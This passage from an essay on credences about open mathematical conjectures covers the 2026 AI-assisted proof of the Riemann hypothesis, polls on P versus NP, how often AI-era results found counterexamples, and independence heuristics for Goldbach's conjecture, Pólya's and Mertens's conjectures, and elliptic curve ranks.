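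How much is missing depends on the goal. Someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, perhaps because another theorem relies on it, now has what they wanted. A mathematician who wanted to know why it is true does not yet understand it, but she can now study any part of the argument knowing that it contains no error, and ask an AI system to simplify or explain it. Tao notes that a human author can also help, though he expects the process to take some time.

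A readable proof that hasn't been formally checked may contain errors. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Brian Conrad, an expert in number theory, had been reading the draft for months.

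## How credences about open conjectures have fared

Until 20 November 2026, an agent whose lamp had to match the truth of the Riemann hypothesis had only a credence to guide it. Riemann called the hypothesis very probable in 1859, in a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. An agent that believed Riemann would have turned the lamp on and scored 10. But one success is weak evidence about the next conjecture, so an agent without a proof needs to know how accurate such credences have generally been.

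### Whether a conjecture is true and when someone will settle it

The credence that a conjecture is true is separate from the chance that someone will settle it by a given date. Riemann's conjecture was correct, but few people foresaw when it would be proved. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. At a dinner the night before the proof, someone suggested to Aaronson that AI would need several more years.

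General rules for predicting when a problem will be solved give widely different forecasts. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) compares two such rules for a problem open for 100 years. If today is a random moment in the problem's lifetime, it has a 100/150 chance, about 67%, of lasting another 50 years. If open problems instead have a constant 2% chance of being solved each year, its chance of lasting that long is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, about 36%. An agent needs such a forecast to decide whether to wait for a proof, but not to decide where to set the lamp today.

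Prediction market prices can mix the probability that a conjecture is true with the probability that somebody will settle it by a deadline. Suppose one contract pays 1 if somebody proves a conjecture by the end of 2030, another pays 1 if somebody refutes it by then, and they trade at 0.18 and 0.02. The first price is low mainly because traders expect the conjecture to stay open. Dividing it by the total of 0.20 gives 0.9, the market's credence that the conjecture is true if somebody settles it by then. Even 0.9 may be the wrong credence for the lamp agent, because true conjectures may be harder to settle than false ones.

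### The polls on P versus NP

The best record of opinion about an open problem comes from three polls on whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2002) conducted the first by posting to newsgroups on theoretical computer science and emailing theorists. The last used an online form. Gasarch compares the results of all three in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other answers | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
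|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

The share of all replies saying that P does not equal NP rose from 61% to 88% because fewer people gave undecided answers, which the online form in 2019 discouraged. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) interprets the rise as growing confidence that P does not equal NP, but the share hardly changed among people who chose a side.

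In a 2019 poll on whether P = NP, 99% of experts (people known to have thought seriously about the problem) chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. These shares don't measure how confident each person was, since an expert with a credence of 0.6 that P ≠ NP would give the same answer as one with a credence of 0.99. The two groups disagreed on whether a computer can always tell quickly if two networks have the same structure, with 70% of the experts saying yes and 60% of the others saying no.

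Gasarch also asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three leading theorists telling them that someone had settled the question, without saying which way. Of 89 people, 17 switched to P = NP. Switching can be reasonable, because a single clever algorithm could prove P = NP, while most people expect a proof of P ≠ NP to take much longer. Suppose someone's credence in P ≠ NP is 0.95, but they think a solution tomorrow is 20 times as likely if P = NP. If a solution is announced tomorrow, their credence in P ≠ NP should fall to 0.95 / (0.95 + 20 × 0.05), or about 0.49.

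P versus NP is still open, so nobody can score these answers. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The result agrees with the majority view, but Quanta Magazine reports that it may have no implications for P versus NP.

### What the results of 2026 show

The many results of 2026 make it possible to look at many conjectures at once. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, with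 78 counterexamples among 372 problems, or 21%.

Suppose one conjecture in five is false and an agent cannot tell which. If it assigns each a credence of 0.8, its average Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a credence of 0.99 scores about 0.20. The agent does well to trust conjectures in general, but if it were nearly certain of all of them, it would lose about two fifths of the improvement that a credence of 0.8 gives over 0.5.

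The true rate of wrong guesses could differ from one in five. A general argument can refute a conjecture without a counterexample, and some problems have no favoured answer. Expectations can also fail in other ways. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions a new algorithm that computes the Fourier transform, a basic calculation in signal processing, in slightly fewer than n log n steps for large n, which many computer scientists had thought impossible.

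Resolved problems are also a biased sample. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 are the 9% it could at least partly solve. The rest may have a different share of false conjectures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes as late as August 2026 had come from problems posed by a single mathematician. Fame also biases the sample, because people have usually tested a famous conjecture on many cases, and one with a small counterexample rarely lasts long enough to become famous. The charge that AI companies picked easy targets applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a test of AI.

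Errors in the proofs are a smaller problem for scoring credences. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* observes that when a published proof turns out to be flawed, its conclusion is more often true than false. Mathematicians may therefore be better at sensing which statements are true than at proving them, though they may also put more effort into repairing proofs of true statements.

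The same results could test a language model's credences. A tester would collect statements that were open when the model's training data ended, ask the model for a credence in each, and calculate its Brier score once someone settled them. The tester would have to negate about half the statements at random, because otherwise a model that always answered 0.8 would look as if it knew something about each one.

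### Estimating by treating quantities as independent

A success rate across many conjectures doesn't reflect what a particular conjecture is about. Mathematicians often estimate a probability heuristically instead, by treating quantities as independent if they know of no connection between them. For primes, the usual starting point is Harald Cramér's model, in which each number n is prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others (ln is the natural logarithm).

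Goldbach's conjecture implies that 100 is the sum of two primes. There are 50 ways to write 100 as a sum of two positive whole numbers. If each number is prime with probability 1/ln 100, or about 1/4.6, the expected number of pairs in which both are prime is 50 × (1/4.6)², or about 2.4. But the numbers in each pair are both odd or both even, and 2 is the only even prime, so only the 25 odd pairs matter. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number in general, so the corrected estimate is 25 × (2/4.6)², or about 4.7, compared with the actual number of 6.

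For 1,000,000, the same method predicts about 5,200 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the chance that no pair consists of two primes would be less than 1 in 10<sup>2,000</sup>, and it shrinks for larger numbers. An agent whose lamp depends on the Goldbach program should therefore turn it on. As with Antihydra, its credence should depend almost entirely on how likely it thinks it is that the model is missing something.

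The Riemann hypothesis supports the model in one respect. Aaronson explains that it limits the difference between the number of primes up to n and the model's prediction to roughly √n, the error expected from chance alone.

### Conjectures that passed millions of checks and were false

Checking many cases can be more misleading than an independence estimate. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every n from 2 to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

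In 1897 Franz Mertens made a related conjecture about the numbers up to n that have no repeated prime factor. He conjectured that the count of those with an even number of prime factors and the count of those with an odd number always differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985, without finding a specific n for which it fails.

The totals for n and n + 1 differ by at most 1, so testing a conjecture at n + 1 adds little evidence to testing it at n. An agent that treated each n as a separate test would have wrongly become almost certain of both conjectures. Treating whether each number has an odd or even count of prime factors as an independent coin toss correctly predicts that both conjectures are false. The running difference between the two kinds would then be a random walk, which keeps changing sign, contradicting Pólya's conjecture, and keeps straying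 further than √n, contradicting Mertens's.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

Independence estimates are less reliable when the objects have structure that the model leaves out. One unresolved example concerns elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians can construct new solutions in fractions by drawing lines through the points that correspond to known ones. Bischoff explains in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that the rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to reach all the others in this way, and that nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

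*A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (Park, Poonen and colleagues, 2016) describes how opinion has changed on whether these ranks have an upper limit. In 1950 André Néron thought a limit probable, but from the mid-1960s most experts who published a guess expected no limit, perhaps partly because the highest known rank kept rising. An earlier heuristic argument for a limit had implied that certain families of curves never exceed rank 8, which known examples contradicted.

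Park and colleagues represent each curve by a random table of whole numbers and calculate a rank from the table. Let H be the curve's height, a measure of how large A and B are. In their model, the chance that a curve of height H has rank at least r is roughly H<sup>−(r−1)/24</sup>. There are roughly H<sup>20/24</sup> curves of height up to H, so the expected number of them with rank at least r is roughly

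H<sup>20/24</sup> × H<sup>−(r−1)/24</sup> = H<sup>(21−r)/24</sup>.

In the model, the expected number of elliptic curves of rank at least r grows without limit as the height limit is raised, if r is below 21. If r is above 21, the expected number is finite even with no limit on height, so the model predicts only finitely many curves of rank above 21. According to *Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves* (2017), an unrelated heuristic from Andrew Granville also suggests 21 as the cutoff.

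When Park and colleagues published, the record elliptic curve had rank at least 28. The record reached 29 in 2024. In September 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) reports that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then found one of rank at least 32, and *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists its 32 independent solutions. theHigherGeometer notes that the rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

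None of these curves refutes the prediction, which allows any finite number of exceptions. The prediction is that no curve beyond some height has rank above 21, which makes it a Σ2 statement in the arithmetical hierarchy. A list of solutions can confirm that one curve has high rank, but no finite list of curves can confirm or refute the prediction. A proof that infinitely many curves have rank 22 or more would refute it. Elkies has proved that infinitely many have rank 19 or more.

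The records count against the model as an estimate of how common high ranks are. The new curve's height is about 2 × 10<sup>221</sup>. Ignoring a correction factor that the model leaves open, the expected number of curves at least that large with rank 32 or more is about 10<sup>−101</sup>. The likely explanation is that record hunters start from special families whose members all have high rank, while the model treats every curve alike. Park and colleagues allow for such exceptions and report Elkies's objection that the heuristic will not be convincing until it also predicts the ranks within these families. *On the Existence of Hyperelliptic Curves over Q(T) with Certain Jacobian Ranks* (August 2026) still calls the model prominent. An agent can reasonably lean towards a limit on rank, but a credence near 1 would place too much trust in a model with a known gap.

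### Making heuristic arguments precise

Accounting for odd and even numbers improved the Goldbach estimate, and accounting for special families may change the estimate for ranks. In both cases a person has to notice the connection and decide how to correct for it. The Alignment Research Center has asked whether a program could do this by fixed rules. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. The program presumes by default that quantities are independent, and each argument can supply a connection that changes the guess.

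Christiano and colleagues set out coherence conditions that a good estimator should meet. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts. It is hard for an estimator to accept sound corrections without also accepting spurious ones. Someone who wanted a high estimate could present only the connections that raise it, much as someone choosing which theorems to prove can push a reasoner's credence up or down. One simple set of rules proved inadequate, and the main problem Christiano and colleagues left open is whether any estimator can succeed.

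The group's 2024 follow-up, on iterated expectations, added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects its guess to be too low, it should already have raised the guess. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run. The follow-up found this requirement hard to check for a given estimator and did not produce an estimator that solves the original problem.
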